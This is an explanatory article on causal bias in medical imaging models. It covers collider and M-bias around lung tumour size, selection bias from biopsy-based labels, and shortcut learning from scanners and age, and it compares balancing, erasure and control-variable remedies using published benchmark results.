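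The test conditions were ideal because the researchers had written the graph themselves and its only collider was one that radiologists can measure. Lin and colleagues point out that a second, unnoticed collider could still be present in the units that the method treats as prognostic, and that the graph has no confounders or effect modifiers. The penalty also removes only linear relationships, so it would miss a unit that stored the square of the standardised size. That does no harm in this simulation but could if very small and very large tumours behaved alike.

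Leaving out size makes predictions less accurate, since size predicts survival well. If the treatment helps everyone equally, using two models can avoid this loss. The first estimates the treatment effect without size. The second keeps the effect fixed at that value and learns the rest of the prognosis from the whole image, as the treatment-offset models do with effects from trials. With exact measurements, this would reduce the error in the simulation to about 1.0 while keeping the effect at 1. It would not work if the benefit varied with tumour size, and a doctor might want to know whether it does.

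### When doctors act on tumour size

The main objection to the 2019 graph is that it has no arrow from tumour size to treatment or to survival. Size is one of the first things doctors assess in a lung tumour, and a large tumour can kill by blocking an airway or invading a blood vessel, however aggressive its cells are. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that a graph for real clinical use would be much more complex.

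With both arrows added, tumour size is a confounder as well as a collider. If the model leaves size out, three backdoor paths are open:

- treatment ← size → survival
- treatment ← size ← aggressiveness → survival
- treatment ← fitness → size → survival

Including size blocks all three paths but opens the path through fitness and aggressiveness. Neither including nor excluding size gives an unbiased estimate unless someone has recorded fitness or aggressiveness. A corrected network that removed size perfectly would leave the three paths open, so the method that fixed the bias in the simulation would cause bias here.

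By the time the lung study appeared, statisticians had been arguing for a decade about which choice leaves the smaller bias.

### The dispute over pre-treatment colliders

Epidemiologists call the bias from conditioning on such a collider M-bias, because the graph looks like the letter M when the two hidden causes are at the top. Many statisticians did not consider it a practical concern. Paul Rosenbaum wrote in 2002 that researchers need not hesitate to adjust for any pre-treatment characteristic. Donald Rubin agreed, and in 2007 he recommended that observational studies imitate randomised trials by balancing everything known beforehand. Ian Shrier questioned this in a 2008 letter, and Rubin replied. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, wrote that Shrier's question remained unanswered and set out to answer it.

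Pearl took his example from Rubin's paper on the effect of smoking on lung cancer, which listed seat-belt use among the factors to adjust for. Pearl argued that seat-belt use reflects both attitude to social norms, which may influence smoking, and attitude to health and safety, which may influence lung cancer in other ways. If the two attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is a pure collider, and adjusting for it creates a bias where there was none. Rubin answered that such cases are rare.

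Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how large each bias is when all relationships are linear. In their model the treatment has no effect, so any estimate other than zero is bias. Every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and each arrow has a strength. Applied to the lung cancer graph, the strengths are:

- a, from fitness to treatment
- b, from fitness to size
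- c, from aggressiveness to size
- d, from aggressiveness to survival
- e, from size to treatment
- f, from size to survival

The biases are then

without size: abf + cde + ef
with size: −abcd / (1 − (ab + e)²)

Each term in the first formula is the product of the strengths along one of the three open paths. In the second formula, only the path through both hidden causes remains. That path has four arrows, so the bias contains a product of four numbers below 1, which is usually small. If all six strengths are 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without size and −0.0017 with it.

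The next table applies the formulas to the lung cancer graph. Here b, d and f are negative because fitness shrinks tumours and both aggressiveness and size shorten survival. A bias of −0.1 means raising treatment by one standard deviation appears to lower survival by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Situation | Bias without size | Bias with size |
|---|---|---|
| Size is only a collider, with all four links at 0.3 | 0 | −0.008 |
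| The same, but size shortens survival (0.3) and doctors treat large tumours more intensively (0.3) | −0.090 | −0.008 |
| The same, but doctors reserve the treatment for small tumours (0.3) | +0.144 | −0.010 |
| Hidden causes have links of 0.7, while size affects treatment and survival only weakly (0.1) | −0.010 | −0.283 |

Leaving out size is at least ten times worse than using it in the second and third rows, but using it is much worse in the last row. It is unsafe to run the analysis both ways and assume that the truth lies in between, because both answers are wrong in the same direction in the second and fourth rows.

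Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting for everything recorded before treatment is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases. For example, when all six strengths are equal, adjusting for the collider gives less bias than leaving it out over about 75% of their possible range. Real strengths are not spread evenly over that range, so 75% is not the probability that adjusting is the better choice in a real study. Ding and Miratrix also cite simulations of large cohort studies in which M-bias was small in most of 178 scenarios, unless the collider had very strong links with the hidden causes.

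They add that pure colliders are hard to find. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and a person's attitude to health surely influences smoking directly. When the hidden causes are correlated, the treatment comparison is biased even if the model leaves out the collider, and including it can reduce that bias. With a, b, c and the correlation all at 0.2, including the collider cuts the bias by 29%.

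Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. His first argument compares the bias introduced by the collider with the bias that correlated hidden causes would leave without adjustment. His formula gives a ratio of 20–30% when the links and the correlation are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 69–92% when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. The percentages he prints are higher, up to 137%, but do not follow from the formula. He therefore calls the two biases comparable, which is fair for strong links and less so for weak ones.

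Pearl's second argument is that including the collider helps in the correlated case only if the two biases have opposite directions, and he sees no reason why they should. In the lung cancer graph, if aggressive tumours wear patients down, fitness and aggressiveness are negatively correlated, and including size reduces the bias by 29%, as before. If instead younger patients are fitter but tend to have more aggressive tumours, the correlation is positive, and including size increases the bias by 13% with the same strengths.

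Nonlinear relationships can make M-bias worse. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, construct a case with two hidden causes, each either present or absent, and a collider that is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The treatment helps people who lack the second hidden cause and harms those who have it. From the probabilities they give, the treatment raises the success rate by 16 percentage points on average, but adjusting for the collider gives an estimate of 6 points. (The article prints both figures with a minus sign.) They describe the case as extreme and agree that M-bias may not be serious without strong dependencies.

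The 2019 lung simulation is also an extreme case. On Ding and Miratrix's scale, its links are about 0.31 from fitness to treatment, 0.71 from each hidden cause to size, and 0.79 from aggressiveness to survival. Fitness and aggressiveness almost completely determine tumour size in the simulation, whereas a real tumour's size also depends on how long it has been growing and how early it was found. If each hidden cause had a correlation of 0.3 with size, with everything else unchanged, the regression that includes exact size would estimate an effect of 0.92 instead of 0.53.

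Including tumour size is probably the better choice for a real lung cancer model, because doctors act on it, it probably affects survival, and its links with fitness and aggressiveness are unlikely to be as strong as in the simulation. The default of leaving colliders out still holds for features that doctors ignore and that do not affect the outcome, but this is rarely true of tumour size.

### A rule that needs less than a full graph

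To apply the backdoor criterion, one has to know how every factor relates to every other. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that requires only two facts about each factor measured before treatment, namely whether it is a cause of the treatment and whether it is a cause of the outcome. The rule has three parts:

1. Adjust for every factor that is a cause of the treatment, of the outcome, or of both.
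2. Leave out any factor known to be an instrument, such as the old shoulder injury that affects only the choice between surgery and radiotherapy.
3. Include any proxy for an unrecorded factor that is a cause of both.

VanderWeele compares the first part with two older rules. They treat tumour size differently depending on which arrows are in the graph:

| Rule | Size is only a collider | Size affects survival but not treatment | Size affects both |
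|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for everything recorded before treatment | Use | Use | Use |
| Adjust only for causes of both treatment and outcome | Leave out | Leave out | Use |
| VanderWeele's rule | Leave out | Use | Use |

In the middle column, fitness still influences survival through tumour size, so treatment ← fitness → size → survival is an open path, and only VanderWeele's rule and the first rule block it. In the first column, the first rule creates M-bias. A network that receives the whole pre-treatment scan in effect follows the first rule, but it also uses features nobody has recorded.

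VanderWeele's rule guarantees that if any selection of the recorded factors is an adjustment set, then the recorded factors that cause the treatment, the outcome or both also form one. But when tumour size affects both treatment and outcome, and neither fitness nor aggressiveness is recorded, no selection is an adjustment set, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Size is still included under the rule, and the arithmetic above supports including it when the links are moderate, but some bias remains.

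The third part of the rule needs care with images. Tumour size is a proxy for fitness, so adjusting for it may help when fitness is a hidden confounder. But size is also a proxy for aggressiveness, and VanderWeele warns that adjusting for a proxy can introduce bias if it reflects both a cause of only the treatment and a cause of only the outcome, because it is then a collider. Whether adjusting for size helps therefore depends on how strongly fitness affects survival directly, which the scan alone cannot show.

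Recording one of the hidden causes would solve this problem. If the model includes both size and a good measure of fitness, adjusting for fitness blocks the path treatment ← fitness → size ← aggressiveness → survival, and the model can adjust for size as a confounder. A score of daily functioning is a proxy for fitness and would block the path only partly. Still, asking the oncologists to write down how fit they judged each patient to be would probably improve the estimate more than a better method of removing size from the image.

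### Datasets that condition on a collider before training begins

An analyst can try to remove a collider that is an input to the model. But choosing which patients to study can also condition on a collider, as with the specialist hospital's records. *A structural approach to selection bias* defines selection bias as the result of conditioning on a common effect, unlike confounding, which results from a common cause.

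Imaging datasets are especially prone to it because they include only patients who had a scan, and often only those who also had a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. Suppose that half of all patients with a suspicious lung nodule are fit and, independently, half have an aggressive tumour. Doctors order a biopsy for 90% of fit patients with aggressive tumours, because the nodule looks dangerous and the patient can tolerate the procedure. They order one for 60% of patients with only one of these characteristics, and for 10% of those with neither. Surgeons operate on 80% of fit patients and 20% of the others, and the rest get radiotherapy. Two-year survival is 30% with an aggressive tumour and 70% without one, regardless of treatment.

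| | Survival after surgery | Survival after radiotherapy | Apparent benefit of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 44.9% | 39.3% | 5.6 points |

Among patients who had a biopsy, 60% of the fit and 86% of the unfit have aggressive tumours, because unfit patients usually got a biopsy only if their nodule looked dangerous. Surgery goes mostly to fit patients, so it appears to help. The bias is in the opposite direction to that in the lung simulation, because fitness makes a biopsy more likely, whereas in the simulation it makes the tumour smaller.

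Removing features from the network's representation can't correct this, because the association between fitness and aggressiveness is already in the data. Adding more patients of the same kind doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues make this point about large research collections of brain scans, which can still have collider bias if some kinds of people are less likely to join or more likely to drop out. They also note that excluding participants who moved too much in the scanner conditions on movement.

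Eligibility criteria can have the same effect. Gorbach and colleagues describe a study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only children whose mothers did not have diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her risk of diabetes and her chance of a premature birth, and her genes may affect both her own risk of diabetes and her child's. The mother's diabetes is then a collider, and the effect of premature birth among the children in the study differed from the effect among all children.

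Prostate cancer imaging has several such filters in a row. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test whether clinical information improves the detection of significant cancer on MRI, using scans from a London hospital group between 2019 and 2024. Men had an MRI mainly because their blood level of PSA, a protein from the prostate, was high or rising. Huang and colleagues expect PSA to predict cancer less well in their data than in the general population because it was already used to select men for the scan. A man with a low PSA who was scanned anyway was probably referred for some other reason, such as an abnormal physical examination, so the reasons for referral will tend to be negatively associated among the scanned men. About 34% of the cohort has significant cancer, far more than in a screening population.

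The second filter is the biopsy. In the planned study, only tissue can establish that a man has significant cancer, while a man with no biopsy and a low suspicion score from the radiologist counts as cancer-free. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from men with low scores, so some cancers in this group go into the data as healthy prostates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 men have low scores and 400 have high ones:

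| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 400 |
| Men with a biopsy | 60 | 360 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 180 |
| Cancers if every man had had a biopsy | 60 | 200 |

In these records, 180 of 186 cancers have a high score, so the radiologists appear to detect 97% of cancers. They actually detect 200 of 260, or 77%. A network trained on these labels would learn that scans that look harmless to a radiologist are harmless, and a test on the same kind of data would appear to confirm this.

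Huang and colleagues plan to check for this with inverse probability weighting, which weights each man who had a biopsy by 1 divided by the biopsy rate in his score group. In the example, each of the 6 cancers in the low-score group counts as 10 and each of the 180 in the high-score group as 1.11, which restores the totals of 60 and 200. The method assumes that, within a score group, men who had a biopsy are like those who did not. This is doubtful in the low-score group, because a doctor who orders a biopsy despite a reassuring scan usually has a reason, such as a very high PSA. The weighted figure would then overstate the number of missed cancers. Weights that also used PSA and family history would be better, but no weighting can account for unrecorded reasons. In the lung example above, the weights would need each patient's fitness and the tumour's aggressiveness, which are the two quantities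 missing from that example.

Some tests for AI systems now include this bias. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) simulates patient data for AI systems that look for drug targets, and some versions contain deliberate errors. In one version, only the fifth of participants with the highest selection score have imaging data. Age and body weight lower the score, while disease severity and the level of a certain protein can both raise it. A scanned participant with mild disease will therefore tend to have a high level of the protein, so a system that analyses only the scanned participants can find a link between protein and disease that selection alone created.

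## Scanner, hospital and patient traits: deciding what to remove and how

A network that detects fractures on X-rays estimates whether the patient has a disease now. Its graph contains no treatment, so there is no backdoor path to block. The graph still helps predict which associations between image and disease will hold at another hospital.

### Which associations hold elsewhere

A simple graph for a diagnostic model has these arrows:

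- The disease has an arrow to the image.
- Age and sex have arrows to the disease and to the image. Glaucoma, for example, is much commoner in old age, and an old eye looks different from a young one even when it is healthy.
- The site has an arrow to the scanner, and the scanner has an arrow to the image.
- Site and disease are associated, because hospitals attract different patients.

Three kinds of path connect the disease to the image, and a network trained to predict well uses all of them. The direct arrow from disease to image should hold wherever the disease damages tissue in the same way. The path disease ← age → image depends on biology and on which patients are in the data. The path from disease through site and scanner to image exists only in the hospitals that supplied the data, so a network that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

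Imaging papers often call age, sex or scanner a confounder, but "covariate" is a clearer word when there is no treatment.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, split the image into features that the disease causes and features that a patient trait such as age, sex or race causes. They call a dataset unbiased if the trait features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known. Their examples show three ways in which this can fail:

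- Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the disease looks different in each group.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease commoner in one racial group.
- A language model extracts the labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately for reports in one of the languages.

Each case needs a different remedy, and developers cannot tell from the images and labels alone which case applies. Some differences between groups are biological. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that ordinary training is appropriate for such differences, and that developers may sometimes even be right to encourage a model to use the trait.

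The harm done by wrong labels also depends on how easily a network can recognise the patient's group. Jones and Glocker trained networks to recognise groups in five datasets of retinal photographs, skin photographs and chest X-rays. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the altered data. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels did not significantly reduce accuracy. Above that, accuracy in the mislabelled group tended to fall. A network that cannot tell the groups apart has to apply the same rule to everyone, so the correct labels in the other group largely make up for the wrong ones.

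Removing features can't correct for differences between sites in how common a disease is. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model from Duke University on images from two other sources, and its performance dropped. Malignant masses made up 36 of 78 test cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a commercial dataset. Even a model that looked only at the tumour would need recalibrating for each dataset.

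### The hip fracture model

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) showed how far a model can rely on covariates. The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images alone, the models predicted all 20 variables tested. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Hospital variables alone, such as scanner, department and priority, predicted fracture better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

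To find out what the fracture model relied on, they kept the 207 test X-rays with a fracture and chose the fracture-free X-rays to resemble them more and more closely:

| How the fracture-free X-rays were chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

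With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, the usual precaution, would have revealed almost nothing. Matching on symptoms also made fractures equally common on the two most-used scanners, which suggests that the hospital sent patients to different scanners depending on their symptoms. The causal path would then be fracture ← fall → department → scanner → image.

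Badgeley and colleagues' model was poorly suited to detecting fractures. They shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels across, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten summary numbers per image. The scanner was the largest source of variation in those numbers. They ran the same check on a model by Gale and colleagues, which had first cropped the X-ray to the hip joint, kept it at 1,024 pixels, and trained on data with a fracture rate of 12%. Its AUC was 0.99 with and without matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. A network is more likely to use a shortcut when the disease is hard to detect.

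An image model's hidden use of covariates also causes trouble for the doctor who reads its result. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the model's prediction with the patient's age, sex and symptoms as if they were independent evidence. This doctor counts the patient's age twice, once from the file and once from the image. The AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap.

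Larger and newer networks have the same weakness. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) studied foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images without a particular disease in mind. One of them, RETFound, learned from 1.6 million retinal images. Sharma used it to detect glaucoma in PAPILA, a small dataset whose healthy participants are younger than its patients. Among healthy eyes, the glaucoma score had a correlation of 0.26 with age. Further training on PAPILA raised the correlation to between 0.47 and 0.50, but the AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, so monitoring the AUC alone would not have revealed the change.

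### What a network absorbs when a covariate is missing

Statisticians have long known that leaving a relevant variable out of a regression biases the coefficients of the others, which they call omitted-variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that shortcut learning is the same thing. Let X be the image, Z a covariate such as age, and Y the outcome, and suppose that their contributions add up:

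E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

Here f_X is the image's own effect and f_Z the covariate's own effect, each shifted so that its average is zero. "Effect" only means a contribution to the prediction, and need not be causal. A network trained on the image alone to minimise the squared error aims at E[Y | X], the average outcome among patients with the same image. To get this, one averages the equation above over the values of Z that those patients have:

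E[Y | X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z] | X ]
= β₀ + f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The last term is the omitted-variable bias, the part of the covariate's effect that the image can predict. It is zero if the covariate adds nothing to the prediction once the image is known, because f_Z is then zero, or if the image contains no information about the covariate. Otherwise, training on more images does not remove it, because it is part of the best possible predictor.

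A network can identify the scanner perfectly from the hip X-rays, so it can absorb the scanner's whole effect. Age is only partly visible in most images, so the network absorbs a corresponding part of its effect.

An invented example with brain scans shows the size of the bias. Let z be a person's age in decades above 65, and let s be the shrinkage of the brain on the scan, in units of the average loss per decade:

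s = z + u
Y = s + 2z + noise

Here u is the person's own deviation from what is typical at that age, z and u are independent with variance 1, and Y is a risk score. Each unit of shrinkage raises the score by 1, and each decade of age raises it by 2. Someone with shrinkage s is on average s/2 decades above 65, so the best prediction from the scan alone is s + 2 × s/2 = 2s. The network therefore gives shrinkage twice the weight it should have.

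### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to change the training data so that the covariate no longer predicts the label. Suppose that 1,000 chest X-rays include 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. Sex then predicts the diagnosis with 95% accuracy. To correct this, the developer shows the network each image from the two rare combinations 19 times as often as the other images. Half of the men and half of the women in the training data then have the condition, so sex alone no longer predicts the diagnosis.

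Balancing takes little computation and needs no change to the network, but the 50 rare images now carry half of the total weight, so the network may memorise them. Discarding images from the common combinations instead would leave only 100 images. Balancing also needs categories, so age has to be cut into bands, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten age bands, two sexes, twelve scanners and two diagnoses give 480 groups, many of them empty.

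A cheaper variant, deep feature reweighting, trains the network on all the data and then retrains only its last layer on balanced subsets.

### Penalising or erasing the covariate

The next family of remedies leaves the data alone and removes the covariate from the network's representation. This can happen during training or afterwards.

During training, the developer can add an adversary, a small second network that tries to predict the covariate from the representation. The developer trains the main network to predict the disease and to make the adversary fail. A feature-separation method divides the representation into one part for the disease and one for the covariate, and penalises statistical dependence between them. The 2019 lung network that isolated tumour size worked in a similar way.

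After training, the developer can erase the covariate from the finished representation:

1. Average the representations of the older patients and of the younger patients, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the representation that stands for age.
2. Remove from every patient's representation its component along that direction.
3. Retrain the last layer on what is left.

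A more thorough version, LEACE, guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the covariate. Sharma found that after erasure, linear classifiers could not predict whether a person was over 60. But a small neural network still could from RETFound's representations of one large retinal dataset, with an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. A model that applies nonlinear layers to the erased features can therefore still use age.

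The penalty must also suit the causal graph. Suppose a disease affects 30 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger ones. A perfect test is positive for exactly those patients. If the developer requires positive results to be equally common in both groups, the test must make at least 20 errors, for instance by missing 10 older patients and wrongly flagging 10 younger ones. When the disease causes the image, it is better to require that the score be unrelated to age among patients with the same diagnosis, which a perfect test satisfies. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) argues more generally that the true causal structure determines which technique achieves the desired independence.

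*CIV-DG* applies the same reasoning to hospitals. Its causal graph has no arrow from hospital to diagnosis, so the model's errors should be unrelated to the hospital among patients with similar demographics. The method trains the network towards this condition.

Jones and Glocker prove a limit on methods that remove information about a trait. Removal changes the model only if an unrestricted network would have used that information, which means that it helped to predict the label in the training data. If patients at the new hospital resemble those in the training data, the information would help there too, and discarding it makes the predictions worse. So removal can improve performance only if the association between the trait and the label weakens or disappears at the new hospital. This explains why comparisons on test data from the same source as the training data have found no consistent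 benefit from these methods. Abdelsamea and colleagues raise a related concern, that forcing a model to be the same across all groups and scanners may suppress differences that matter for diagnosis.

### Adding the covariate as a control variable

Pfeuffer and colleagues propose to do what a statistician would do in a regression, and put the covariate into the model. Their method has five steps:

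1. Divide the patients into parts, and train a network on all but one part to predict the outcome from the scan.
2. Freeze the network and use it to turn the scans in the part left out into representations.
3. In that part, fit a regression of the outcome on the representation and the covariate together, with a ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients small. If the covariate's effect is curved, the regression uses a flexible curve for it.
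4. Repeat this with each part left out in turn, and average the resulting models.
5. For a new scan, calculate the prediction with every value of the covariate in a reference population, and average these predictions.

The last step has the same form as the adjustment formula, with the image in the place of the treatment:

prediction for image x = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] P(z)

In the invented example, the regression gives shrinkage its correct weight of 1 and age a weight of 2. Averaging over age turns the age term into a constant, so two people with the same scan get the same score. The developer can replace P(z) with the distribution of ages at the new hospital. A doctor can also combine the score with the patient's age without counting age twice, at least when the contributions are additive.

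If the network receives age as an extra input and everything is trained together, the training data cannot determine how much of the prediction comes from the scan and how much from age, because a large network can reproduce the effect of age from the training scans alone. Fitting the regression on scans that the network has not trained on, as in double machine learning, guards against memorisation.

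### What erasing age discards

Erasing methods and the control method target different quantities. Pfeuffer and colleagues split the image's own effect into the part that the covariate predicts, E[f_X(X) | Z], and the remainder. They prove that any prediction unrelated to the covariate is at least as close to the remainder as to the image's own effect. In the example, the predicted part is the shrinkage that is normal for the person's age, and the remainder is the shrinkage beyond that. Methods that remove the association with age therefore also remove age-related brain changes from the prediction, even if those changes raise the risk of disease.

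Take two people who both have a shrinkage of 1, which is typical at 75 but unusual at 65. In the invented example, the methods give them these scores, leaving out constants:

| Method | 75-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the scan alone | 2 | 2 |
| The same network, with age regressed out of its output | 0 | 2 |
| Network penalised for any link between its output and age | 0 | 0 |
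| Remainder after subtracting what is normal for the age | 0 | 1 |
| Control variable, averaged over age | 1 | 1 |
| Control variable, with the person's own age | 3 | 1 |

Regressing age out of the score after training makes the score unrelated to age, but the younger person's remainder is still twice the correct value because the network had already learned the doubled weight. In this example the penalty leaves the network nothing to use, since the scan shows only shrinkage and every function of shrinkage is related to age. A real scan has other features that the penalty would not remove.

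Which row is right depends on the graph. Suppose age shrinks the brain and shrinkage raises the risk of a later disease (age → shrinkage → disease). The older person's shrinkage is then as dangerous as the younger person's, and the scores in the second, third and fourth rows wrongly leave it out. The choice between the last two rows depends on where the age term 2z comes from. If it reflects biology, such as ageing blood vessels, it will hold elsewhere and the model should use the person's own age. If it arose because the study recruited healthy volunteers from a younger population, averaging over age removes it.

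Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease has a different graph. Both the disease and ageing shrink the brain, which makes shrinkage a collider (age → shrinkage ← Alzheimer's). Among people with equally shrunken brains, old age makes the disease less likely because it offers another explanation for the shrinkage. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* warns that a classifier which relies on shrinkage alone may misdiagnose healthy older people and do worse in younger patients. The remainder, shrinkage beyond what is normal for the person's age, is informative here. Averaging over age would be a mistake because it would discard the correction that the person's own age provides.

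The choice is easier for a scanner. It has no arrow to the disease, and its association with the disease comes from how hospitals assign patients to machines. If a new hospital assigns them differently, the developer can balance the data across scanners, erase scanner information or penalise the model for using it, without losing any biological information.

| What the graph shows | Example | What to do |
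|---|---|---|
| Covariate affects only the image, and its link with the disease is local | Scanner | Balance, penalise or erase |
| Covariate changes the tissue, and the change raises the risk | Age, shrinkage and a later disease | Control for age and keep the change |
| Covariate and disease cause the same change | Age and Alzheimer's disease | Give the model the patient's own age |
| Link between covariate and disease will be the same in the new setting | Age and glaucoma in a similar population | Leave it in |

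### Does erasure remove shortcuts or biology?

If a model becomes less accurate after a developer erases age and sex from it, either the model was using age as a shortcut, or the disease changes the image in the same direction as ageing, so erasing age also removed signs of the disease. Sharma calls the second case overlap and designed a test to tell the two apart.

The test pairs each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If the accuracy lost through erasure came from a shortcut, the loss should disappear in the paired data, but if it came from overlap, it should persist. Removing any direction from a representation lowers accuracy somewhat, so Sharma also erased directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and counted only the loss beyond what this caused. Sharma averaged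 the results over 20 pairings.

Sharma applied this to six foundation models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model and disease. In the full data, erasing age and sex always lowered the AUC, by 0.008 to 0.090. In the paired data, the extra loss was never more than 0.001 when Sharma could match on both age and sex. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, but matching on age was enough to remove the loss. For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, matching on age alone left a small loss that seemed biological but disappeared after matching on sex too.

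Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses, but the evidence against overlap is weaker than it appears. In one check, Sharma created an overlap by shifting the representations of diseased patients along the age direction. Erasure then caused a loss of 0.125 in the full data, but the test measured a loss of only 0.007, because the classifier rebuilt most of the erased signal from other parts of the representation. The test can't reliably detect losses below 0.005, so it could miss a moderate overlap. The images did not include brain scans, where an overlap between ageing and disease seems most likely.

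### The UK Biobank experiment

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested their method by predicting heavy drinking from brain MRI scans in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. They used 14,617 scans for training and 4,505 for testing. To create a known bias, they resampled the training data so that heavy drinkers were mostly younger. They resampled the test data so that age and drinking were unrelated. Each method had 5,000 resampled scans per repetition, which the control method split between training its networks and fitting its regressions.

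Where a method's prediction depended on the person's age, they averaged it over the ages in the training data. The AUCs on the balanced test data, averaged over five repetitions, were:

| Training data | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by age | Scan only | 0.702 |
| Confounded by age | Scan only | 0.614 |
| Confounded by age | Age as an extra input, trained together | 0.612 |
| Confounded by age | Age regressed out of the representation | 0.624 |
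| Confounded by age | Age erased with LEACE | 0.642 |
| Confounded by age | Last layer retrained on balanced subsets | 0.672 |
| Confounded by age | Age as a control variable | 0.686 |

Confounding lowered the AUC by 0.088, and the control method recovered 0.072, about four fifths of that loss. Both of its unusual steps were necessary. When the network and the regression used the same scans, the AUC was only 0.635. When the model used each person's real age instead of averaging over ages, the AUC was 0.560, worse than with the scan alone, because the model had learned a link between age and drinking that was absent from the test data.

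Some of the control method's advantage may come from averaging three networks, which on balanced data brought its AUC to 0.710, slightly above the single network's 0.702.

The resampling also made men much more likely than women to be heavy drinkers, in both the training and test data, and Pfeuffer and colleagues treated this association as part of the signal to recover. By their formula, 73% of men and 27% of women are heavy drinkers, so a classifier that knew only a person's sex would have an AUC of 0.73. The networks could therefore have reached 0.70 mainly by recognising male and female brains. The result is good evidence that the method can stop a network from using age, but not that it can isolate the effects of alcohol on the brain.

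### Where the control method fails

The method assumes that the contributions of image and covariate are additive. This may not hold in the Alzheimer's example if a given amount of shrinkage means something different at 55 than at 85. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

The method also requires a measurement of the covariate. Age, sex and scanner are usually on record, but a patient's general fitness seldom is. If the measurement is noisy, the method removes only part of the bias, and in simulations more data did not remove the rest. Bias also remains if the covariate has a curved effect and the regression fits only a straight line. That bias grew with the sample size, because the network became better at predicting the part of the effect that the line missed from the image.

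The method also fails when the image fully reveals the covariate. For example, dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, and the ink is visible in the image. Inked moles are more often cancerous, but no amount of data can determine how much of the difference in cancer rates to attribute to the ink and how much to the moles' appearance, because any function of the ink is also a function of the image. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the possible error in the image's own effect grows with the factor 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the covariate. The factor is about 1.3 when ρ is 0.5 and about 10 when ρ is 0.95, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

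In that situation, the part of the image's effect that the covariate doesn't predict (the remainder) can still be estimated correctly. Penalising during training and regressing out afterwards both target it correctly, given enough data. These erasing methods are therefore adequate for ink marks and scanners, and go wrong mainly with traits that the image partly reveals, such as age in a brain scan.

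### The benchmark of feature-separation methods

Pfeuffer and colleagues did not test methods that separate features during training on the brain scans. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of these with balancing. They used three datasets, each with one covariate that takes two values:

- Handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the covariate is thin or thick writing.
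- Chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the covariate is sex.
- Cross-sectional scans of the retina, where the task is to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the covariate is an artificial filter that imitates noise from the scanner.

In each training set, the covariate matched the label in 95% of the images. Müller and Berens then tested the models on balanced data and on reversed data, where the covariate matched the wrong label in 95% of the images. A network that relies on the covariate should fail on the reversed data. They also tried to predict the covariate from the part of the representation meant for the disease, where 50% is chance, to check how much information about the covariate remained there.

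| Method | X-rays, balanced test (AUC) | X-rays, reversed test (AUC) | Retina, reversed test (AUC) | Sex predicted from the disease part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
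| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

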